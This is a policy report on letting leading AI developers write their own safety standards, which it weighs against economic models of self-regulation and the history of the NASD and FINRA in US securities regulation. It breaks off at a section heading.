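# Letting leading AI developers write the safety standards, and the record of delegated self-regulation

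## What it means to let firms write the safety rules that bind them

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to have minimum internal standards for their own safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline follows from a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Each company will also hire an outside auditor and aim to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

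Industries were writing their own rules long before AI. Stockbrokers, accountants, power companies and aircraft makers have all written or policed the rules that governed them, usually with some government oversight. Some of these arrangements produced strict rules that firms obeyed. Others kept competitors out or produced rules that nobody enforced. Because the term "self-regulation" covers all of them, it is a poor guide to how any one will turn out. It helps to ask first which part of the regulatory work the government delegates.

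### Four jobs

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) cite Canada's flammability rule for dolls and soft toys to show how little in current AI rules an engineer could test. A toy fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no comparable test for a phrase like "unexpected ways" in an AI rule. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic.

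Somebody had to draft the toy rule, and a public authority had to approve it to make it binding. Somebody has to check toys by burning samples, and somebody has to punish the maker when the samples fail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work for AI slightly differently, into setting standards, giving regulators a view of what developers are doing, and securing compliance. Separating drafting from approval is useful here because governments so often delegate drafting while keeping the power to approve.

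A government can delegate any one of the four jobs (drafting, approval, checking and punishment) to private hands while keeping the rest. In American aviation, a private nonprofit association called RTCA drafts the detailed standard for aircraft software, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to accept it as a way of meeting FAA safety regulations. Approval is the job governments least often give away alone, but under the US Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935, the Secretary of Agriculture could impose compulsory inspection on an auction market only if two thirds of the growers voting agreed. A regulator delegates checking when it writes the rule and lets a manufacturer's own staff certify that the product meets it. With punishment, a public inspector could fail a factory and leave it to the trade association to expel the owner, or to the insurer to cancel the policy.

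### From direct regulation to the champion firm

Most real arrangements bundle the jobs. The table gives the typical division of labour, though individual cases stray from it.

| Form | Drafts | Approves | Checks | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government regulation | Agency | Agency or legislature | Agency | Agency or courts |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Industry body | Supervising agency | Industry body | Industry body, with appeal to the agency |
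| Standards committee | Engineers from many firms | Agency, if the standard is to have legal force | Agency or a private certifier | Agency or courts |
| Delegated certification | Agency | Agency | The manufacturer's own staff | Agency |
| Champion firm | The firm | Government, mostly by deferring | Mostly the firm | Government, in principle |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm | The firm | The firm, or an auditor it hires | Nobody |

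A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body of firms in one industry that writes and enforces rules for them, usually under a government agency. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerages must belong to in order to trade securities. FINRA drafts the rules, inspects its members and can fine or permanently bar them. Its supervising agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve, reject or change those rules and hears appeals. *Model for Effective Regulation*, from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, notes that the role of self-regulation varies by country, but that where it is large, it has almost always developed under a statutory regulator.

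A champion firm is a single company that the state has designated, protected or relied on to lead an industry, and whose judgement it accepts on technical or safety matters. AT&T held that position in American telephony for much of the twentieth century. The government defers because nobody else understands the system as well, or because it wants the company to win, and often for both reasons. No committee of rivals votes on the firm's decisions, so no competitor is there to object when the firm is lenient with itself. Punishing the firm also means damaging a company the state relies on or wants to succeed.

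Standards committees and delegated certification fall between the SRO and the champion firm. A standards committee includes many firms, as an SRO does, but it has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), industry experts write the standards, and most of those experts work for companies that will later adopt them. Large companies can pay people to do this full time, but small firms and public interest groups mostly can't. In delegated certification, the regulator trusts one company's people, as it does with a champion firm, but only to check compliance with rules the regulator still sets.

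The distinction between a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and a champion firm depends partly on how many members the SRO has. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes an SRO for AI modeled on FINRA, but concedes that FINRA has more than 3,000 members while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen. A body that small could have FINRA's legal form and still sometimes behave like a few champion firms.

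The voluntary pledge is at the far end, where the firm does everything and can stop doing it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models once they are running and rates voluntary self-regulation the weakest, mainly because a pledge binds only the companies that sign it. It does not cover a provider that stays out or somebody running an openly available model on their own machines. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged in 2023 that self-regulation was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough.

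Direct government regulation is less common than it may seem. Hadfield and Clark point out that even the European Union, which has gone furthest in passing AI law, leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. The EU then requires companies to comply with those standards, while the United States and Britain encourage them to. Much of the rest is what regulatory theorists call enforced self-regulation, in which the law requires a company to assess its own risks and write its own plan for managing them. Sometimes an official or a hired certifier has to approve the plan.

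### Capture, entrenchment and weak enforcement

Critics of these arrangements tend to call them "capture" without elaborating. The word covers at least three different complaints, which the toy rule can help distinguish.

Capture occurs when a regulated industry comes to steer rules or regulators toward its own interest. For example, the big toy makers might lend a ministry its fabric experts for ten years, until the ministry shares the makers' idea of a reasonable burn test.

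Entrenchment is an outcome in which the rules protect established firms by making it harder to enter the market or compete with them. For example, the ministry might require every toy maker to run its own burn laboratory when only the three largest makers have one.

Another outcome is weak enforcement, where rules exist but breaches are rarely found or lightly punished. For example, the burn test could be excellent, but the ministry tests only one doll a year and the fine is less than the price of the doll.

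Entrenchment can leave children safe but their parents overcharged, while weak enforcement puts the children at risk. Neither outcome proves capture. A ministry with no money enforces rules badly even if industry has no influence over it, and a well-meant rule can be too expensive for a small firm.

The classic theory of regulatory capture was about entrenchment. The economist George Stigler held that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Later work extended the idea to rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term "capture" only when industry influence has produced a result against the public interest, which excludes lobbying alone and policy failures in which industry played no part. In early 2024 they conducted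 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought entry barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

That last argument seems right about the cost of compliance, which is small next to the cost of computing, but it is less convincing about what the rules might forbid. A rule against releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would hurt a rival whose business depends on open release, however rich it was. Another interviewee described how one text could produce both bad outcomes if large companies wrote their existing practice into law, which would require nothing new of them and force everyone else to catch up.

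### What a rigorous standard would look like

In this report, a standard is rigorous if it binds the firms that wrote it, someone finds and punishes breaches, and it tightens as knowledge grows.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a rule can apply to a firm without constraining it. Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a company, which requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records. The business chooses the objectives and decides what counts as meeting them, so a careless company could comply by setting low objectives and keeping good records. A rule that every member already satisfied when it was drafted also requires no change from them, although it may still be worth having if it stops them from slipping back.

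The second condition requires both inspection and serious fines. A firm that is inspected often but fined trivially can treat the fines as a business expense. Without inspection, breaking the rules is probably worth the risk even if the fines would be ruinous.

Voluntary rules do badly when new evidence makes them look too lax and tightening them is expensive. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models, which the company explained by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a self-regulatory organization (SRO), no member can abandon the rule on its own, but the members can vote together to relax it unless the supervising agency stops them.

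### The case for and the case against

The best argument for letting firms write the rules is that they know things nobody else knows. Much of what a regulator would need to judge an AI model, such as its training methods and safety test results, is either secret or known only to the people who did the work. Thomas adds that government hiring and salary rules make it hard to recruit these people and harder to keep them. An industry body can pay market wages out of members' fees.

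Industry fees can pay for a good deal of supervision. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, nearly the size of the SEC's. In *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, Cook links industry funding to how often FINRA's members are examined. FINRA or the SEC examines every member at least once every four years, and new members within their first year. Cook was running FINRA at the time, and the frequency of examinations is weak evidence of their thoroughness, but few agencies could match the schedule.

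A self-regulator like FINRA can change its rules faster than a legislature can, which matters because AI models change faster than brokerage does. A minor change to a FINRA rule takes effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. Major revisions often take a few months. The fast track can also be used to loosen rules. Compulsory membership also addresses the competitive disadvantage of spending more on safety than rivals do, and a statute can let competitors agree on standards without breaking antitrust law.

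Another argument for delegation is that a central government regulator could be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies could do this without any corruption, and that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who all stand to lose from AI, would also pressure the agency. An industry body should therefore be compared with the kind of agency a country is likely to get.

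But the people with the most expertise also bear the cost of strict rules. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release*, a review of self-regulation in the securities markets, treated conflicts of interest as inherent in the system and said that competition between exchanges put pressure on both their regulatory efforts and their funding. *Self-Regulation Revisited*, a summary of that review by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that as an industry consolidates, its self-regulatory organization depends on fewer members for most of its money and may hesitate to discipline them. This concern matters more for AI than it did for brokers. If a dozen members paid equal shares, each would supply about 8 per cent of the budget.

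The other objection concerns accountability. Peirce, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, complained that FINRA had put an important part of the securities markets under a regulator that answers to almost no one. Hadfield and Clark call the general problem a democratic deficit. Everyone agrees that aeroplanes should not fall from the sky, so engineers can reasonably work out the details among themselves. People do not agree on how much risk or unfairness to accept from an AI system in return for its benefits, and an engineer's opinion on that is worth no more than anyone else's. The public often can't even read the result. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them. (In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that standards which European law relies on must be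 free to read.)

Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly compared the SRO model with other designs and found that its benefits outweigh its known weaknesses. That finding deserves some weight, though the SEC was judging a system it runs.

The two sides are partly arguing about different regulatory tasks. Expertise is a strong reason to let firms draft, a fair reason to involve their people in checking, and hardly any reason to let them approve or punish. Conflict of interest does the most damage in checking and punishing. Firms can also fund regulation without controlling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses.

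### Why the results are hard to measure

It is hard to settle this by counting accidents, because the accidents people most want to prevent are rare. If the chance of a disaster in any year is 2 per cent under one regime and 1 per cent under a better one, the worse regime still has a 36 per cent chance of a clean record over fifty years (0.98 to the power of 50), against 61 per cent for the better one. A clean half-century is therefore only weak evidence of which regime a country has. Likewise, thirty years without a disaster is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one every ten years.

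Comparison groups are also scarce. A country normally has one aviation regulator and one set of rules for stockbrokers, each covering its whole industry at once. Comparing industries doesn't help much, because governments tend to delegate where the technology is difficult and officials are short of expertise, and things would go wrong more often there anyway. Comparing an industry before and after a reform can also mislead, because reforms usually follow disasters, and the years after a disaster are likely to look better than the disaster year whatever the reform did.

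Counting fines doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a rise in fines can mean more misconduct or better policing. Capture is even harder to measure. Wei and colleagues chose interviews partly because political influence is difficult to quantify and mostly happens out of public view. Their interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so any verdict that a policy had failed the public would depend on whose goals were used to judge it.

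The remaining evidence comes mostly from individual cases: the text of the rules before and after industry gave its input, how often inspectors visited, what happened to firms that broke the rules, and the reports that investigators wrote when something failed. Those reports are the richest source, since investigators can compel testimony and read internal messages. They also overrepresent failure, because nobody holds an inquiry into a crash that good rules prevented.

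## What economic models predict when firms write and enforce their own rules

Economists have modelled self-regulation since the 1970s. Their models help predict which rules a group of firms will make too strict, which it will make too lax, and what might change those choices.

### Why small groups win

Stigler (1971) wanted to explain how relatively small groups obtain regulation that favours them. According to ProMarket (2021), he took his answer from the collective-action theorist Mancur Olson: lobbying takes joint effort, and a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million customers to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million, more than enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, while each customer loses $10, too little to justify the time needed to read the rule.

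Stigler probably overstated his argument. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. The argument also assumes that customers are inattentive, which stops being true after a disaster. But it suggests that a handful of frontier developers (the companies building the most capable general-purpose models) would lobby effectively whether or not they were right.

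### Setting the bar for entry

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) models a market in which sellers know how good their service is and buyers don't. Buyers will therefore pay only for average quality. The best sellers leave because they can earn more elsewhere, so average quality falls, and so does the price. A minimum standard excludes the worst sellers, which raises average quality and the price, and some of the better sellers return. Leland found that this sometimes leaves society better off, depending partly on the cost of providing quality.

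A regulator acting for everyone would raise the standard until the gain from better quality no longer covered the loss from having fewer sellers. With fewer sellers, the remaining members of a profession can charge more, and the profession counts this as a gain even though buyers pay for it. Leland concluded that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high. Professions also often exempt existing members from new entry requirements, so those members lose even less when the requirements are raised.

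The result is less firm than its fame suggests. Healthcare Economist, summarising the model, reports that the standard a profession chooses is usually either too high or too low, and that certification, which tells buyers who has passed a test but lets everyone else keep working, would probably do better than licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), assumed instead that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease, and found it was no longer generally true that an unregulated market supplies too little quality. This finding is mostly a reason to doubt the need for a standard, and does not settle who should write one.

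Applying Leland to safety raises another problem. The standard in his model is too high for buyers, who want a good service at a low price. If a bad product also injures people who never bought it, that standard might be about right for the public.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Leland treats the profession as a single decision-maker, whereas Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm takes the price as given and produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals that price. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If something raises the small firms' marginal costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more without selling less.

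The dominant firm gains if this price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost. At unchanged output, the price rises by

c / (1 + e / (s × (1 − m)))

where c is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, e is how strongly demand responds to price, s is how strongly the fringe's supply responds to price, and m is the dominant firm's market share. With invented values of 0.5 for e, 1 for s and 60 per cent for m, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by $4. The dominant firm would profit from that rule even if complying added $3 to its own average cost.

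Raising a competitor's costs is easier for a dominant firm than cutting prices to drive the competitor out, because the firm doesn't have to lose money first and gains even if the competitor survives. Salop and Scheffman point out that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator". They also found that a rule raising everyone's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits, provided that newcomers can't easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. So a group of firms may accept an expensive rule because their customers will pay for it.

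Many safety rules impose a fixed cost, which doesn't change the cost of making one more unit. The damage comes from small firms closing or never starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier work had concentrated on variable costs.

In another invented example, a large toy maker sells 20 million toys a year and a small one sells 200,000, each earning $3 a toy. A new rule requires every maker to run a test laboratory costing $2 million a year. That is 10 cents a toy for the large firm and $10 a toy for the small one. The large firm's profit falls from $60 million to $58 million. The small firm's profit of $600,000 becomes a loss of $1.4 million, and it closes.

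The large firm still isn't obviously better off. To recover the $2 million, it would have to either take over all the customers of four such rivals at the old price or raise its price by 10 cents. If it already had a laboratory, the rule would cost it nothing, and it would gain whenever a rival closed. This is a reason to check whether a proposed standard resembles what its largest supporter already does.

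Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that regulations can harm competition even when they improve health or safety on balance. His examples were the US requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the industry.

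### Policing one's own members

An SRO also has to catch its own members breaking rules, and here it has the opposite incentive. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled an SRO whose only aim is its members' welfare. A customer gives a member, such as a broker, money to invest. Only the broker knows whether the investment did well, so after a good result the broker can report a bad one and keep the difference.

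The customer can make honesty worthwhile for the broker by offering a fee for good results. The more often somebody investigates reports of bad results, the smaller this fee can be. A self-regulatory organization acting for brokers therefore prefers to investigate rarely, since customers then have to pay more for honesty. Nobody in the model cheats, but customers lose through the fees, and some decide that investing isn't worth it.

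In simplified form, cheating doesn't pay if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose a broker can gain $10,000 by lying about one investment. If the expected penalty is smaller than that, the customer has to cover the gap with a fee. The table uses invented numbers throughout.

| Who decides on enforcement | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Fee needed for honesty |
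|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 22% | $50,000 | $11,000 | None |
| SRO alone | 10% | $30,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| SRO, with a supervisor that may step in | 18% | $50,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, a supervising agency would open its own investigations until brokers faced an 18 per cent chance of detection and a $50,000 penalty. This is less enforcement than customers would choose, because the agency's investigations cost more than the SRO's. The SRO wants to spare its members and their customers the cost of the agency's investigators, so it raises its own enforcement just enough to keep the agency out. DeMarzo and colleagues also found in the full model that the threat of government enforcement makes the SRO stricter, but only by enough to pre-empt the government.

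The lower penalties come from an earlier version, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000), *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*. It also finds that an SRO enforces its rules more vigorously when customers have better alternatives to its members, so a government agency isn't the only outside pressure that works. And if investigations become cheaper, the SRO might do fewer of them. Industry experts may well be able to check each other at lower cost, but this common argument for self-regulation is weaker if lower costs don't lead to more checks.

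Firms have a reason to want strict enforcement, because customers pay less when they expect to be cheated. *Misselling through Agents* includes this incentive in a model of firms whose salespeople may sell customers unsuitable products. Under self-regulation, the firms in the model still choose too low a standard, even when they can commit themselves to penalties as firmly as a government could. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can even leave customers worse off than having none, because its investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose through a broker's reputation.

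These customers all have a contract with the firm, but someone living near a chemical plant can't offer its owner a fee for honesty. With no fee and the enforcement in the table's second row, cheating is profitable, so the owner will probably cheat.

The threat of government action also works only if the agency knows what the self-regulatory organization (SRO) is doing. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten 2018) models an SRO that can announce one level of investigation and carry out another. The SRO then stops investigating altogether and leaves the work to the government, at greater cost.

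Van Koten tested this with 216 participants in a laboratory in Prague, pairing people who played the SRO with people who played the government for ten rounds. In the main version, the predicted outcome paid the SRO 8 and the government 6. Both would have earned more, 11 and 13 respectively, if the SRO had investigated thoroughly and the government not at all. Yet by the last few rounds, 75 to 85 per cent of pairs across the different versions made the choices the theory predicted. This is good evidence that people learn to respond to these incentives. But the instructions used neutral language, so the participants weren't thinking about regulation, and the experiment is weak evidence about how real regulators behave.

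Van Koten's fairly light remedy is for the government to verify that the SRO carries out the policy it announced and to punish it if it doesn't. The published version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), concludes that government may need to oversee both the SRO and its members.

### Acting before the law does

Firms can also regulate themselves to stop a law from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assumed that consumers must spend money and effort organising to get a law passed. Firms can then voluntarily restrain themselves enough that campaigning for the law is not worthwhile.

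Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pollution law would be worth $100 million to consumers and that campaigning for it would cost them $60 million. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $40 million to consumers, the law would add less than $60 million, so consumers have no reason to campaign. They end up about as well off as if they had paid for the campaign and won, and the firms avoid the stricter law. If the campaign cost $110 million, firms wouldn't need to offer anything, because it would cost consumers more than the law was worth.

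Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on data about toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. However, places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution. The finding still fits the theory and supports the case for voluntary action, which critics tend to overlook.

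How long the benefit lasts depends on what the firms did. A company that has rebuilt a plant to pollute less will probably keep running it that way, but one that has published a safety policy can withdraw it once the threat of legislation has passed.

### What to look for in the cases

In Leland's model, firms set standards too high, while in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, they enforce rules too weakly. The results differ because an entry standard falls mostly on people outside the group, while an investigation falls on a member. Together the models predict that firms will write strict rules where the burden falls on outsiders and lenient ones where it falls on themselves, unless an outside power can act.

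One industry body could do both, demanding costly qualifications from newcomers while rarely inspecting established members. Whether it looked strict or lenient would depend on which of its rules someone read. The best evidence for the prediction would be a body that became stricter with its members when a government threatened to intervene and relaxed when the threat faded. A body that repeatedly punished its largest members without such a threat would be evidence against it.

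Strict rules for members don't by themselves refute the prediction. Salop and Scheffman showed that firms can profit from a costly rule if customers pay for it. Members may also accept demanding rules that nobody intends to enforce.

### How AI companies influence policy

In most of these models, firms have the power to set a standard directly. In AI policy, companies can often influence a rule without formally writing it. Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, about how that influence works. Most of the interviewees worried about weak AI rules, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most at the time.

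| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or prominent executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

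Agenda-setting comes closest to letting firms draft the rules. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety rules, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023. One said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A legislator with no draft may start from the company's. A former congressional staffer said companies also move the argument into technical detail, where they have more data than anyone who disagrees with them.

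The threat of government action depends on officials knowing what firms do, so firms can weaken it by withholding information. One interviewee cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that fast innovation, gaps in what regulators know and concentrated resources all make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, who often work for the companies concerned.

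The counts measure the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, not how much it changed a law. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the interviewees at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, which probably explains why enforcement came up less often. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

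### What the models leave out

The biggest omission from the models described here is probably shared liability. In these models, a member has no reason to fear another member's mistakes, but an accident at one company can bring lawsuits, new laws or a collapse in demand for all of them. Suppose twelve firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that would cost every firm $500 million. If stricter inspections halved that chance, each firm would save about $27.5 million a year in expected losses from accidents at the other eleven. It should vote for the inspections if they cost it less than that, even if it cares only about profit. If customers instead responded to an accident by moving to a competitor, each firm might benefit from its rivals' carelessness.

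Professional pride is harder to model. Many engineers would be ashamed to sign off on something dangerous, and some would resign rather than do it. An SRO's inspectors may also care more about doing the job well than about members' profits, especially if they don't expect to work for a member later. This can make a private body stricter than its members would like, though members who notice can cut its budget.

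The models also assume that an SRO's members all want the same thing, but a large firm might welcome inspections that would ruin a small one, and a careful firm might want a careless one expelled. The models further assume that everyone knows the possible outcomes. Companies building a new technology may set a weak standard because they don't know what can go wrong, and a threat from a government that doesn't know either won't help much.

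## Stockbrokers: the NASD and FINRA

American stockbrokers have written their own rules under a federal supervisor since the 1930s. The arrangement failed badly in the 1990s, the government reformed it, and in November 2026 the brokers' regulator asked for permission to undo one of the main reforms. Economists have studied the industry closely, partly because much of its data is public. Several plans for an AI regulator would copy its regulatory structure.

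### How the system works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made stock exchanges responsible for disciplining their own members. It did little about dealers who traded shares by telephone, away from any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form an association that would write and enforce rules under SEC supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year.

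At first a firm could stay out of the NASD, but members gave each other trade discounts that they denied to outsiders. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public, so expulsion now puts a broker out of business. In July 2007, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*, the SEC approved the merger of the NASD with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

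FINRA's staff draft the rules, its board approves them, and the SEC has final authority over them. On 29 December 2025, FINRA filed new rules on how much of their own money day traders must keep in their accounts. The SEC approved them on 14 April 2026, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). Many changes take effect sooner. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, a running list of filings, has ten entries between 15 October and 23 November 2026, and six of those changes took effect as soon as FINRA filed them. Four of the six dealt with the stock market's move to longer trading hours. Approval isn't automatic, however. In another entry, the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to reject changes to FINRA's arbitration procedure.

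Since 1975 the SEC has also had the power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules on its own initiative. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that it rarely does. That could mean that FINRA anticipates the SEC's objections when it drafts rules, or that the SEC doesn't review them very closely. We can't tell which from the number of interventions.

FINRA's examiners visit firms and review their records. If they find a breach, FINRA can settle with the firm or bring a case before one of its own hearing panels. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Some brokers have challenged FINRA's enforcement powers as unconstitutional. The SEC can also examine and punish the same firms directly.

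FINRA's members pay for its work. FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million in 2026 and has budgeted operating expenses of $1,224 million. About two thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's income, trading volume and number of brokers. About a quarter comes from charges for services such as registration. The budget assumes no income from fines, and the board must separately approve anything paid for with fine money. FINRA therefore doesn't need fines to pay its staff, which removes one incentive to impose them.

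FINRA has a board of 23, with 12 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three and the public governors from candidates recommended by its nominating committee. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), 156 large firms elect three governors and 2,847 small firms also elect three. A large firm's vote therefore counts about 18 times as much as a small firm's, although large firms employ most of the country's brokers. In 2026 the board re-elected its chair, Scott Curtis, who is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial.

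The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, thinks the public majority on FINRA's board has less influence than it appears to. In its *FINRA Governance Review*, PIABA argues that the structure still lets the industry "exert substantial control". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concludes nearly the opposite from the same board: that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulatory organisation.

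### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling one. Dealers made money from investors through the spread, the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price.

Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If every dealer quoted only even eighths, such as $20, $20.25 and $20.50, the spread could not be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 at a 25-cent spread, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

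Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared quotes from all of 1991 for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with those for 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges. Odd eighths were almost entirely missing from the quotes for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, while traders on the exchanges used the full range of eighths.

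Christie and Schultz found that neither a preference for round numbers nor the amount of trading could account for the pattern. Such a preference would have been an innocent explanation, since traders negotiating over a volatile or expensive share may settle on coarse prices to save time. Christie and Schultz had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they raised tacit collusion only as a question.

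The dealers' reaction to the findings then provided better evidence. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began quoting odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined individual dealers' quotes for Apple and Microsoft and found that almost all of the dealers had switched together. A preference for round numbers would not explain why they switched so suddenly after the newspaper reports.

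The Justice Department sued 24 large dealers in July 1996 and settled with them at once, without an admission of wrongdoing. Its investigators had listened to recorded telephone calls in which some traders pressed others to stop narrowing the spread. The settlement required the firms to record and monitor a sample of future calls.

### What the NASD had let pass

In August 1996 the SEC published a report on the NASD, which found that it had known for years about the dealers' pricing convention and hadn't properly investigated it. One of the NASD's own rules had made things worse by limiting each dealer's spread to 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest spreads. A dealer who offered investors a better price could therefore force competitors to do the same, which gave those competitors a reason to discourage better prices.

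The NASD had also been lax when dealers refused to honour their quotes or reported trades late. It was much keener to pursue a group of small firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The dealers hated these firms, and the SEC found that the NASD had put unusual effort into investigating them and had made it harder for firms planning this kind of trading to join. This is very close to what the economic models predict, which is that an industry body will be strict with newcomers and easy on its established members.

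By then the NASD had already moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The order also contained 14 undertakings, including strong public representation in the NASD's governance and an independent internal audit function, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The NASD eventually sold Nasdaq, which ended its double role as the market's owner and regulator.

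The SEC wrote its own rules on prices instead of leaving them to the reformed NASD. The rules required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than the dealer's own quote. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell sharply as the rules came in, with no loss of market quality. This reform probably did the most for investors, and it worked by exposing dealers to competition.

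Investors recovered some of what the wide spreads had cost them through a private class action, which 37 firms settled for about $1.03 billion. In 1999 the SEC, the supervising agency, penalised 28 firms and 51 individuals a total of about $26 million, roughly a fortieth of the settlement.

Throughout the affair the SEC had the power to reject the NASD's rules, inspect its files and punish its members, and it used that power forcefully once the scandal was public. But two academics with a year of price data had found the problem, not the SEC. The SEC's legal power had little effect until someone outside the industry could see what NASD members were doing. That was possible because every quote left a record, and most forms of misconduct don't leave one.

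### Brokers with a record

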